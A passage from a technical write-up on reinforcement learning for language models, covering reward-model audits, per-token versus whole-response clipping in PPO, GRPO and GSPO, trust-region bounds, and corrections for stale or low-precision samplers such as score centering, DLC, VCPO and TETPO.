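pairs, ideally from different prompts. With 125 pairs, the developer would raise the alarm at 85 or fewer agreements. If the baseline also has to be estimated, the test needs about 260 pairs from each policy. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 480 pairs with a known baseline.

Repeated audits need a stricter threshold. Ten independent audits, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per audit reduces that chance to 5% but raises the number of pairs needed to about 230.

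Agreement can fall because the pairs have become harder, even if the reward model hasn't become worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model's agreement would fall from 75% to 65% if the typical difference in true score shrank from 1.1 points to 0.62. This can easily happen when training makes a policy's responses more alike. Having two people label some of the same pairs would help distinguish the two causes, since their agreement with each other would also fall if the pairs had become harder.

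A better audit compares each new response with one from the label policy on the same prompt. The reward model's scores predict how often people will prefer the new response. If the prediction is 75% and people prefer it only 65% of the time, the reward model has overestimated the policy's progress. About 125 pairs are again enough to detect this difference, though a sample this small could still miss rare failures.

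## PPO clipping on responses thousands of tokens long

Retraining the reward model does not address drift from the sampling policy. PPO and GRPO limit that drift mainly by clipping each token's probability ratio separately, while the reward usually applies to the whole response. A response of several thousand tokens can therefore become far more or less likely without any single token's ratio leaving the clipping interval.

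### When the clip removes the gradient

Let $w$ be a token's importance weight relative to the sampling policy, called its ratio, and let $A$ be its advantage. Without clipping, the token contributes $wA$ to the objective, with gradient $wA\,\nabla\log\pi$. The table shows what remains of this gradient after clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
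|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the token's probability | Raises the token's probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the token's probability | Lowers the token's probability |

The clip never blocks a correction after the policy has moved the wrong way, but the correction's strength is proportional to the ratio $w$. A token with positive advantage whose ratio has fallen to 0.1 gets a tenth of the correction it would get at a ratio of 1. If a token has negative advantage and its ratio has risen to 50, the correction is 50 times as strong, and this multiplier has no upper limit.

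On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, apart from numerical differences between the sampling and training software, so clipping has no effect. On later steps, clipping can remove the gradient from a token's own term, but it doesn't limit how far the token's ratio can move. If the upper clip limit is 1.2, a token with positive advantage and a ratio of 1.19 still has its full gradient, and the next step may raise the ratio to 2. The token's term then has zero gradient, so it does nothing to bring the ratio back down. Updates from other tokens can raise the ratio further, because all the token probabilities depend on the same parameters.

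*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO does not keep the ratios inside the clipping interval or enforce a trust region (a fixed limit on the distance between the new policy and the sampling policy). *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) makes the same point for language models and attributes PPO's success to informative gradients, other stabilising techniques and the general robustness of stochastic gradient ascent.

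### Ratios and probabilities

The ratio is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved at a single token. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, for a ratio of 0.81, just inside the clipping interval. Another token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, for a ratio of 100, although its probability changes by much less.

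The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change than the rise to 0.01. If all other tokens keep their relative frequencies, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.19 for the fall and 0.0099 for the rise. The ESS fraction is also lower after the fall, at 0.22 compared with 0.51 after the rise, because the fall makes the other tokens together 20 times as likely as before. The clip can therefore block the less damaging of the two changes while allowing the other.

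Qi and colleagues therefore replace the ratio test with a limit on the change in the sampled token's probability. In five large training configurations, their method was faster and more stable than GRPO. A model with 1.7 billion parameters also learned faster when they removed the clip only for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1, so the ordinary clip evidently stops many harmless updates.

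### Small changes multiply

A response's probability ratio is the product of its token ratios, so 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.2, at the upper edge of the clipping interval, make the response $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, times as likely. If 4,096 tokens each have a ratio of 1.001, the response becomes about 60 times as likely without any token being clipped. Token ratios could realistically fall on the same side of 1, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and so pushes them all in the same direction.

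PPO ignores this multiplication. Let $w_t$ be the ratio of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, and $R$ the reward, between 0 and 1. The true improvement in average reward is

$$J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t - 1\Big)\Big].$$

Without clipping, PPO's objective amounts to a simpler quantity, the surrogate, which adds the changes instead of multiplying the ratios:

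$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w_t-1)\Big].$$

For two tokens with probability ratios $w_1$ and $w_2$, $w_1w_2-1$ equals $(w_1-1)+(w_2-1)+(w_1-1)(w_2-1)$, and the surrogate leaves out the last term. If both ratios are 1.2, the surrogate gives 0.40 instead of 0.44. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.2, it gives 20 instead of about 83 million.

### A bound on what the surrogate leaves out

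Trust-region theory limits the gap between $L$ and the true improvement. If $L$ is larger than the greatest possible gap, the average reward must have risen. For $T$ tokens, the omitted part is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w_t-1)\Big(\prod_{j>t}w_j-1\Big),$$

multiplied by the reward and averaged over old responses.

Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions, over every text that could come before. The average of $|w_t-1|$ is at most $2D$. The factor in large brackets compares the two policies on the rest of the response. Each of the $T-t$ remaining tokens can add at most $D$ to the distance between them, so this factor has an average size of at most $2(T-t)D$. Multiplying the two limits and adding over all positions gives

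$$\big|J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{old}}-L\big| \le 4D^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t) = 2T(T-1)D^2.$$

The bound grows with the square of the length because every pair of tokens can contribute an error. Pinsker's inequality gives $D \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the largest KL(old, new) at any single token, so the gap is at most $T(T-1)\delta$.

For 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001 nats, this classical bound is 1,677. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the true improvement can't exceed 1, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

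Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, last revised in 2026, derive much tighter bounds. The main improvement comes from bounding the KL divergence over the rest of the response by $(T-t)\delta$, so that, by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{(T-t)\delta/2}$. This bound now grows with the square root of the number of remaining tokens, and its sum over positions grows as $T^{3/2}$. Other versions use the divergence over the whole response, $K$ in KL or $D_{\text{seq}}$ in total variation, which can be small if only a few tokens have drifted.

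| Bound on the gap | Values assumed, with $T$ = 4,096 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\delta$ | $\delta$ = 0.0001 | 1,677 |
| $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$ | $\delta$ = 0.0001 | 35.0 |
| $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ | $\delta$ = 0.0001, $K$ = 0.01 | 8.2 |
| $4T D\,D_{\text{seq}}$ | $D$ = 0.005, $D_{\text{seq}}$ = 0.05 | 4.1 |

Even the best values in this example, 8.2 and 4.1, exceed the whole range of the reward, although Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-vacuous. The last row assumes that the two policies' distributions over whole responses differ by at most 0.05 in total variation. That assumption alone means the average reward can't change by more than 0.05 in either direction, which is far more informative than the bound of 4.1.

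The $T^{3/2}$ bound is useful for very small drifts. For a 4,096-token response, it falls to 0.1 when the largest per-token KL divergence is about $3\times10^{-7}$ nats. If that divergence is 0.0001 nats, the bound stays below 0.1 only for responses of up to 82 tokens.

The guarantee still fails if it uses the average drift instead of the maximum. Qi and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $4S$, where $S$ is the sum of the average total variation distances at each token. But the surrogate gain $L$ is at most $S$ for these rewards, so it can never exceed $4S$, and the bound can't guarantee any improvement.

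### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which applies the limit to whole responses. For each token in the batch, the training code computes KL(old, new) over the full vocabulary. If any token's KL exceeds a threshold, the response containing it contributes nothing to the gradient. A variant uses the average KL over the response's tokens instead of the maximum.

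One reason to drop the whole response is that PPO's clip does not always limit a bad token's gradient. The danger is greatest in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. A tiny numerical difference between the sampling and training software can change which experts process a token, and the token's probability may then jump.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a ratio of about 900, but they print the two probabilities the wrong way round. They give 0.9 under the sampling policy and 0.001 under the policy being trained, which by their own definition makes the ratio about 0.001. With a negative advantage, PPO would clip that token's gradient to zero. Swapping the probabilities gives a ratio of 900, and the gradient is then 900 times as large as for a freshly sampled token, even though the policy may not have learned anything that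 explains the difference. Ratios average 1 under the sampling policy, so at most one sampled token in 900 can have a ratio this large, but a batch of millions of tokens could still contain many.

Masking alone does not provide the guarantee, because the bounds require every text the policy could produce to stay below the threshold, including texts that are not in the batch. Masking discards a response only when this condition fails, in which case the bounds no longer apply and the few discarded responses may account for much of the full objective. Li and colleagues state this clearly and claim only that masking tests the condition and removes the noisiest gradients. They recommend keeping at least 70% of responses, but a single discarded response already proves that the condition is false, so the 70% rule is better understood as a check on the quality of the gradient estimate.

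They also derive a guarantee that accounts for discarded responses by subtracting the discarded fraction from the certified improvement. Discarding 10% of responses therefore lowers the certified improvement by 0.1 points of reward. The remaining error term can grow exponentially with response length.

The maximum rule also rejects long responses more often. If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the rule keeps 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens but only 4% of those with 32,768. This could seriously distort the training data for mathematical reasoning, where hard problems often need long solutions. Li and colleagues suggest averaging $|w_t-1|$ over the response as one way to reduce the bias.

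The experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with GRPO and measured progress on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. PPO's clip made training less stable than unclipped token-level importance weights did, and the AIME score got worse. Masking with a maximum threshold of 0.05 nats, or an average threshold of 0.001, kept training stable. Looser thresholds of 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for the average kept it stable only when used together, probably because the maximum catches sudden jumps and the average catches drift spread over many tokens.

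These results support masking as a practical technique, but they do not test the theory, because the maximum threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the 0.0001 in the numerical example. At 4,096 tokens, this threshold gives a $T^{3/2}$-type bound of about 2,600, even after limiting every total variation distance to 1.

### Clipping responses instead of tokens

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also makes one decision for the whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the token ratios with their geometric mean:

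$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

PPO's clipping rule then applies to $s$, so clipping removes the gradient from every token in the response, and all tokens in an unclipped response receive the same weight. Because $s$ is an average over many tokens, it stays close to 1, and the clipping interval has to be much narrower. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for the token ratios in their GRPO runs.

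At 4,096 tokens, the GSPO interval corresponds to a whole-response ratio between 0.29 and about 5, whereas the upper limit of the GRPO interval, applied to every token, would give $10^{425}$. GSPO therefore limits accumulated changes far more tightly. But its interval does not narrow as responses get longer, so at 32,768 tokens it allows a ratio of about 490,000. As with PPO, the gradient stops at these limits, but the policy can still move past them.

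GSPO also reduces the damage from a single extreme token. If one of 4,096 tokens has a ratio of 900 and the others have a ratio of 1, then $s$ is 1.0017. Clipping removes the response from the gradient if its advantage is positive. If the advantage is negative, the response still contributes, but its gradient grows by only 0.17%, whereas GRPO would multiply that token's gradient by 900.

Averaging can also hide drift. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.2 and half have a ratio of 1/1.2, then $s$ is exactly 1 and the response is not clipped, although every token's probability has changed. *HISPO* (2026) raises the related objection that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit.

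Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, making four updates from each batch. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but learned more from the same amount of computation. On this model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that processed the same response, so GRPO needed Routing Replay, a technique that fixes the choice of experts while the policy updates, to converge. GSPO trained stably without it.

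The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker than these results. Zheng and colleagues argue that a token-level weight cannot correct the distribution because it relies on one sample from each next-token distribution. But a weighted single sample is still correct on average, and the gradient averages over many samples. The surrogate's error arises because token-level weights ignore how the probabilities of earlier tokens have changed. GSPO does not correct that error, because taking the $T$-th root brings the weight of the whole response back to almost 1. Its advantage more likely comes from the stricter clip and the more even weights.

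### Two, four and eight updates per batch

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers returned to token-level ratios. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) justify these ratios with the expansion used above. When all the ratios are close to 1, their product is approximately 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1, so the token-level gradient approximates the true one well. The approximation should get worse as the policy takes more steps away from its data, and they tested this directly.

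The researchers again used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. Each update used 1,024 responses, and they collected enough responses at a time for one, two, four or eight updates. With eight, the last update used responses from a policy that was seven updates old. The clipping interval was 0.8 to 1.27, and the experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

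| Updates per batch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method, and the clip had nothing to do |
| 2 or 4 | Training collapsed early without clipping or without Routing Replay |
| 8 | Clipping was not enough with the weaker form of Routing Replay, but training was stable with the stronger form |

The weaker form of Routing Replay reuses the experts that the training software selects for the old policy, while the stronger form reuses those that the sampling software selected. Both also change the policy that training optimises, since the model would sometimes have selected different experts without replay. This bias may explain why the weaker form did better at two updates per batch and the stronger form at four and eight.

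Making several updates per batch helped stable runs use more hardware at once and finish sooner, but their peak scores were similar to those of stable runs with one update per batch.

Clipping was necessary in the Qwen runs but made matters worse in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could determine whether a clip removes harmful updates or useful ones. In the Qwen runs, the clip compared two versions of the policy inside the training software, so numerical differences from the sampling software could not trigger it, and a separate cap of 5 limited the importance weights. Researchers disagree about whether the clip should use the old policy's probabilities from the training software or the sampling software. The Qwen experiments are the stronger evidence on repeated updates, because they vary the number of updates while keeping the size of each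 one fixed. However, they cover only one kind of model, which sampled its responses at low numerical precision as a deliberate stress test.

### Why clipping can work without a guarantee

Each product that the surrogate leaves out averages exactly zero under the old policy, so it creates an error only to the extent that it is correlated with the reward. The bounds are pessimistic because they are calculated for the case where this correlation is as strong as possible at every position, which is very unlikely with real rewards.

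Effective sample size (ESS) is a more realistic measure for the same example. At 0.0001 nats per token, a response of 4,096 tokens has drifted by at most 0.41 nats. If the log ratios are Gaussian, the ESS fraction is at least 44%, so 1,024 old responses are about as informative as 450 fresh ones. With rewards of 0 or 1, importance sampling with the full weights would estimate the new policy's average reward with a standard error of about 0.02. The drift can therefore be small enough to measure the improvement directly, even though the classical bound is 1,677.

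This reassurance does not hold at larger drifts. The masking experiment's average threshold of 0.001 nats per token would allow a drift of 4.1 nats over 4,096 tokens, at which the ESS fraction would be about 0.03%. Full importance weights would then be no more useful than the bounds, and stable training would have to depend on something else.

Perhaps only a few updates do serious harm. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100%. Without any limit on drift, training collapsed, even with the very small learning rates common in this work. They then blocked only the updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, yet blocking them kept training stable. When they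 raised the threshold to 0.8, training was no longer stable.

PPO's clip would also block all of these updates if it measured the ratio from the same sampling policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a fall of 0.5 or more at least halves it. The ratio is then at most 0.5, below the clip's lower limit of 0.8. The clip is crude and also stops many harmless updates, but it would catch the ones that caused the collapse in this experiment.

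Clipping also limits how much a policy can learn from one batch before new responses replace it. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from that of the importance weights by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using responses from older versions of the policy. Removing only the weights from GRPO made almost no difference, but training collapsed when they removed the clip as well. They conclude that the clip matters mainly as regularisation that keeps each update small, and that a much wider clipping interval is often safe, even on fairly old responses.

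That result fits the clip range. If most ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the weights change those tokens' gradients by at most 20%, so leaving the weights out should matter little. The clip, by contrast, determines whether the next step pushes a token's probability again. Yao and colleagues have no formal guarantee that clipping improves the policy, and the evidence for it is still a set of training runs that stayed stable with it and collapsed without it.

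## A sampler that falls behind the trainer

Clipping compares the current policy with an older one, and in most training systems more than one policy could serve as the older one. These systems generate responses with a sampler and compute gradients with a trainer. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to each token even when their parameters are the same, and the differences grow when the sampler's parameters are out of date. Researchers call the total difference the training-inference mismatch. The right correction depends on how much of the mismatch comes from outdated parameters and how much comes from differences between the programs.

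### Rounding errors and old parameters

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. A sampler produces one token at a time, while a trainer processes a whole response at once, so they may add the same numbers in different orders and get different results. Many developers increase this difference by running the sampler at lower precision to save time and memory.

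A trainer that waits for the slowest response in every batch leaves hardware idle, so asynchronous systems let the sampler continue with older parameters while the trainer keeps updating the policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the updates made while the sampler writes a response from those made while the finished response waits for the trainer. Suppose the sampler writes half of a response with version 10 of the policy and half with version 12, and the trainer uses it at version 15. The average token is then four updates old, one from the writing and three from the wait. A backlog of finished responses therefore makes the data staler even if the sampler has recent parameters.

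To measure the two causes separately, the trainer needs one extra forward pass using the sampler's parameters. Let $q$ be the sampler's probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability with the sampler's parameters, and $p$ the trainer's current probability. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical error}}.$$

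If the three probabilities are 0.50 for $q$, 0.49 for $p_{\text{old}}$ and 0.35 for $p$, the policy lag is −0.34 nats and the numerical error is −0.02. The split is exact, but it requires the old parameters or a record of their probabilities. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that asynchronous systems often lose this record. Without it, a threshold meant to limit the lag also reacts to the numerical error.

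### A constant error and a growing one

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used the split to follow both errors through training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each step used 64 problems with eight responses per problem, and each response earned a reward of 1 or −1. They ran each setting three times for 40 steps. Their stale sampler was set to receive new parameters every 64 steps, which is longer than a run, so it generated every response with the initial parameters. Another sampler received new parameters after every step but stored them in 8 bits.

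They judged each run by its deviation from on-policy training. To compute this, they took the average KL divergence between the run's next-token distributions and those of a matching on-policy run, on fixed texts that the initial model wrote. They then divided it by the noise floor, the average divergence between two independent on-policy runs. A deviation of 1 means the run ended about as far from the matching on-policy run as a second on-policy run would.

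The 8-bit sampler's numerical error stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training, while the stale sampler's policy lag grew roughly a hundredfold. When Li, Zhou and Lan combined the two defects, the numerical error stayed the same size, and by step 40 the lag had reached the same level as with the stale sampler alone.

An error of only 0.02 nats per token added up to 8.9 nats on long responses, a factor of more than 7,000 in probability. Two fairly simple methods still corrected it. The first multiplies each token's gradient by its importance weight $p/q$, capped at 2. The second is score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed.

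Score centering removes a bias that appears even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, and the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5 while the sampler gives it 0.6. If the two probabilities matched, the gradients that raise and lower the token's probability would cancel on average. Here the sampler produces the token too often, so training raises its probability. If the sampler then copies the trainer but still produces the token too often, the probability keeps rising. Subtracting the group's average reward does not fully prevent this, because a half-written response that is heading for a correct answer still has a positive expected advantage. Score centering calculates the average gradient at each position from the sampler's probabilities and subtracts it. In practice, the 128 most likely tokens are enough.

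The table gives results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model after 40 steps. On-policy training raised its test accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | Deviation, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy | Deviation, stale sampler | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
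| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Score centering fully corrects for the numerical error but fails to correct for the lag. Marek and Ryabinin had found a similar contrast, and they also tested a model with 30 billion parameters. The model trained stably without any correction when the sampler used 8-bit floating point. When they reduced the sampler to 8-bit integers with a 4-bit cache, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, compared with 12% for capped importance weights and less than 5% for every other method. They chose errors this severe because milder ones caused no visible differences within the runs they could carry out.

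### How the lag feeds on itself

Numerical error adds roughly the same bias to every update. Policy lag adds a bias that depends on how far the trainer has already moved. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in the trainer's parameters after $k$ steps without a new copy for the sampler. The larger $\Delta_k$ is, the more the token probabilities differ from the sampler's. Those differences bias the gradient, and the biased gradient adds to the next change:

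$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k + \eta\,(g_k + b_k), \qquad b_k \approx -M\Delta_k.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_k$ the on-policy gradient and $b_k$ the bias that remains after correction. The matrix $M$ determines whether that bias opposes or reinforces the change so far. If the bias reinforces the change, the next step moves the policy further, which increases the lag and then the bias.

Suppose the gradient alone would move the policy by one unit per step, and at each step the bias adds 5% of the change accumulated since the sampler was last updated. After 40 steps the policy has moved 121 units instead of 40. Copying the trainer's parameters to the sampler after step 20 resets the accumulated change to zero and reduces the total movement to 66 units.

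Tokens that usually lead to wrong answers show where the reinforcement comes from. Suppose training has already lowered the probability of one such token from 0.5 to 0.05. Fresh batches would seldom contain it, so training would seldom lower its probability further. A stale batch still contains it half the time, and score centering applies close to the full gradient each time. An importance weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 would reduce the gradient to the right size. In the experiment, the mean lag at step 20 under score centering was −0.66 nats for tokens with a negative advantage and −0.37 nats for tokens with a positive advantage. Under importance weighting, the two groups had about the same lag.

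Li, Zhou and Lan also halved the learning rate. The size of the accumulated change depended only on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, as expected from the loop. The extra movement under score centering grew faster than linearly with this product. A curve with a squared term explained 98.7% of the variation, compared with 90% for a straight line, and the squared term was positive in all six separate fits.

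The formula for the bias is much less accurate. At step 20 under score centering, the predicted and measured biases had a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with at most 0.07 for pure noise, but the predicted bias was 136 times too large. Using exact weights instead of the linear approximation reduced the excess to a factor of 4 but lowered the cosine similarity to 0.28. The experiment therefore supports the existence of a loop more strongly than it supports this description of it.

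*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that how far the policy moves matters more than the number of updates. The experiments trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and the number of updates between copies to the sampler. Every run was stable when the product of the two was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and every run collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. If the sampler receives new parameters half as often, the trainer therefore needs roughly half the learning rate.

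### When the effective sample size falls below one half

Importance weights interrupt the loop, but capping them at 2 removes much of the correction for tokens with larger ratios. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li, Zhou and Lan found that the ESS fraction for uncapped single-token ratios fell below one half at step 11, when the mean lag was −0.15 nats per token.

A Gaussian model would put the crossing later. With Gaussian log ratios, the ESS fraction is $e^{-2\text{KL}}$ and the mean lag $\mu$ is minus the KL divergence, so the fraction reaches one half at

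$$\mu = -\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx -0.35.$$

The run reached that lag at step 14. At a lag of −0.15, the Gaussian formula gives an ESS fraction of 0.74, so the real ratios had a much heavier upper tail than the formula assumes. Very few tokens can cause this. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 33 and the rest share a ratio slightly below 1, the ESS fraction is 0.49 while the mean lag is only −0.03.

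With capped weights, a low ESS fraction is mainly a warning of bias. The cap of 2 keeps any single token from dominating the batch, but it also gives the token with a ratio of 33 a weight of only 2, which leaves out 94% of its correction.

The policy's deviation rose above the noise floor at about the same time. It was 1.4 at step 10, 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. By step 40 the model solved 0.5% of the test problems, down from 33.4% before training. The match with step 11 is only approximate, because Li, Zhou and Lan logged the ESS at every step but saved the 1.7-billion-parameter model only every five steps. The deviation could have risen above the noise floor at any point between steps 10 and 15, a range that also includes the Gaussian prediction.

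The threshold is also of little use for judging whole responses. A mean lag of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 15 nats over 100 tokens, and whole-response weights would be useless at that distance because the token weights multiply. Token-by-token correction may stop working when the token-level ESS fraction falls to one half, but the batch stops being useful for estimating the new policy's average reward much earlier.

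### Clipping against the wrong policy

PPO's clip should stop a policy from repeatedly pushing the same stale tokens, but only if it measures movement from the sampler's parameters. The PPO runs by Li, Zhou and Lan instead measured it from the trainer's policy just before each batch. When the bad token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, its ratio to the sampler's probability is 0.1, and the clip would block any further reduction. But its ratio is 1 when measured from the start of the batch, so the token receives its full gradient. The clip then limits only the movement within a batch, here four updates, and doesn't account for the lag from earlier batches.

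With the stale sampler, this clip did not protect the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The model ended at 699 times the noise floor with the clip and 534 times without it. Accuracy was 0% in both cases, so that difference probably means little.

The choice of reference may explain a disagreement between the two groups. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO survived a sampler up to 64 steps old but collapsed with an 8-bit sampler. They calculated every ratio from the sampler's logged probabilities, so their clip did react to the lag. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the collapse to numerical error outside the ratio, but a ratio calculated from the sampler's logged probabilities includes that error. The better explanation here is the original one, that the clip suits ratios that come from changes in the policy but works badly on ratios that come from rounding.

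Li, Zhou and Lan propose the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), which treats lag and numerical error separately. It clips the ratio $p/p_{\text{old}}$, which is affected only by lag, and uses score centering to remove the bias from numerical error. It also copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler whenever the token-level ESS fraction falls below one half.

On the smaller model, DLC had a deviation of 1.9 and an accuracy of 31.7%, almost the same as capped weights with centering. It had a larger advantage on the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

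| Method, stale sampler | Deviation at step 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 57.6% |
| DLC | 0.6 | 51.9% |
| Capped weights, same copying rule | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| Capped weights | 115 | 0.5% |
| Score centering | 7.6 | 15.9% |

Each DLC run needed only one copy, at step 20, 35 or 36. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clip's reference, because DLC also adds centering and takes one update per batch, while the PPO runs took four. The table also omits capped weights with centering, the method that came closest to DLC on the smaller model.

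Without the copying rule, two of three DLC runs fell below the model's initial accuracy, and their policies began to write answers of about 26 tokens. Their deviation stayed at the noise floor because it was measured on texts from the initial model, and the damage appeared in texts that model would rarely write. The damage was visible in the policies' own responses, where about 90% of the KL divergence from the initial policy came from tokens to which that policy gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapses. The ESS could miss the same kind of change because it is computed from the sampler's responses, but in the three runs with the copying rule it triggered a copy in time.

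In this implementation, DLC took 113 seconds per step, compared with 50 for on-policy training. The extra forward pass took 54 seconds, about 19 of which were unnecessary. The experiment shows that training can be stable with a very stale sampler, but it does not show that this saves time.

### Lowering the learning rate or flattening the weights

Copying parameters restores the ESS by removing the lag. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang and colleagues leave the lag in place and reduce the learning rate when the ESS falls. Their method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), uses

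$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS fraction of the batch}}{\text{ESS fraction of an on-policy batch}}}.$$

If the on-policy fraction is 1, a batch with an ESS fraction of 0.25 gets half the usual learning rate and one with 0.01 gets a tenth. This square-root scaling comes from a rule of thumb for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size with Adam, a common optimiser. It also suits plain gradient steps, because the variance of a step is roughly proportional to $\eta^2/\text{ESS}$, so making $\eta^2$ proportional to the ESS keeps the noise per step constant.

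VCPO gives each response a single weight, capped at 8 in the gradient but uncapped in the ESS calculation. It also chooses the reward baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. Responses with large weights and large gradients count most towards this baseline because they contribute most of the noise. In ablations, each part improved stability and accuracy, and the combination worked best.

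The table compares VCPO with synchronous training for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Maximum lag with VCPO | Accuracy: VCPO / synchronous | GPU hours: VCPO / synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 updates | 41.9% / 38.4% | 90 / 143 |
| MATH-500 | 10 updates | 71.6% / 72.0% | 93 / 134 |
| AIME 2025, with tool calls | 2 updates | 27.8% / 26.7% | 169 / 420 |

VCPO kept roughly the same accuracy while using 40% to 69% of the computing time, and it stayed stable at lags of up to 128 updates. With whole-response capping alone, the ESS collapsed first, then the KL divergence from the sampler jumped and the reward fell. A fixed learning rate ten times lower prevented a sudden collapse but slowed learning and lowered final accuracy. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to the reward did not prevent collapse and reduced the best accuracy.

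VCPO did worse in a single test by Li, Zhou and Lan on an 8-billion-parameter model, reaching 42.6% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for capped token weights and 55.3% for on-policy training. Their sampler never received new parameters during the run, so VCPO could only slow the trainer down. They also used plain gradient steps instead of an Adam-type optimiser.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights instead of the learning rate. For each prompt, TETPO raises the whole-response weights to the largest power between 0 and 1 that gives an ESS of at least 85% of the group size. For example, if one of eight responses has a weight of 5 and the others have weights of 0.5, the ESS is 2.7, or 34% of the group. A power of 0.40 raises it to 6.8, or 85%, and the heavy response then counts 2.5 times as much as each of the others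 instead of 10 times. The tradeoff is that the weighted group represents a policy between the sampler's and the trainer's.

Tempering never sets a weight to zero, but TETPO still applies PPO's clip afterwards. After division by the group's mean, the heavy response in the example has a weight of 2.1, above the clip limit of 1.2. If its advantage is positive, it contributes nothing to the update, so TETPO can discard the response that the new policy favours most.

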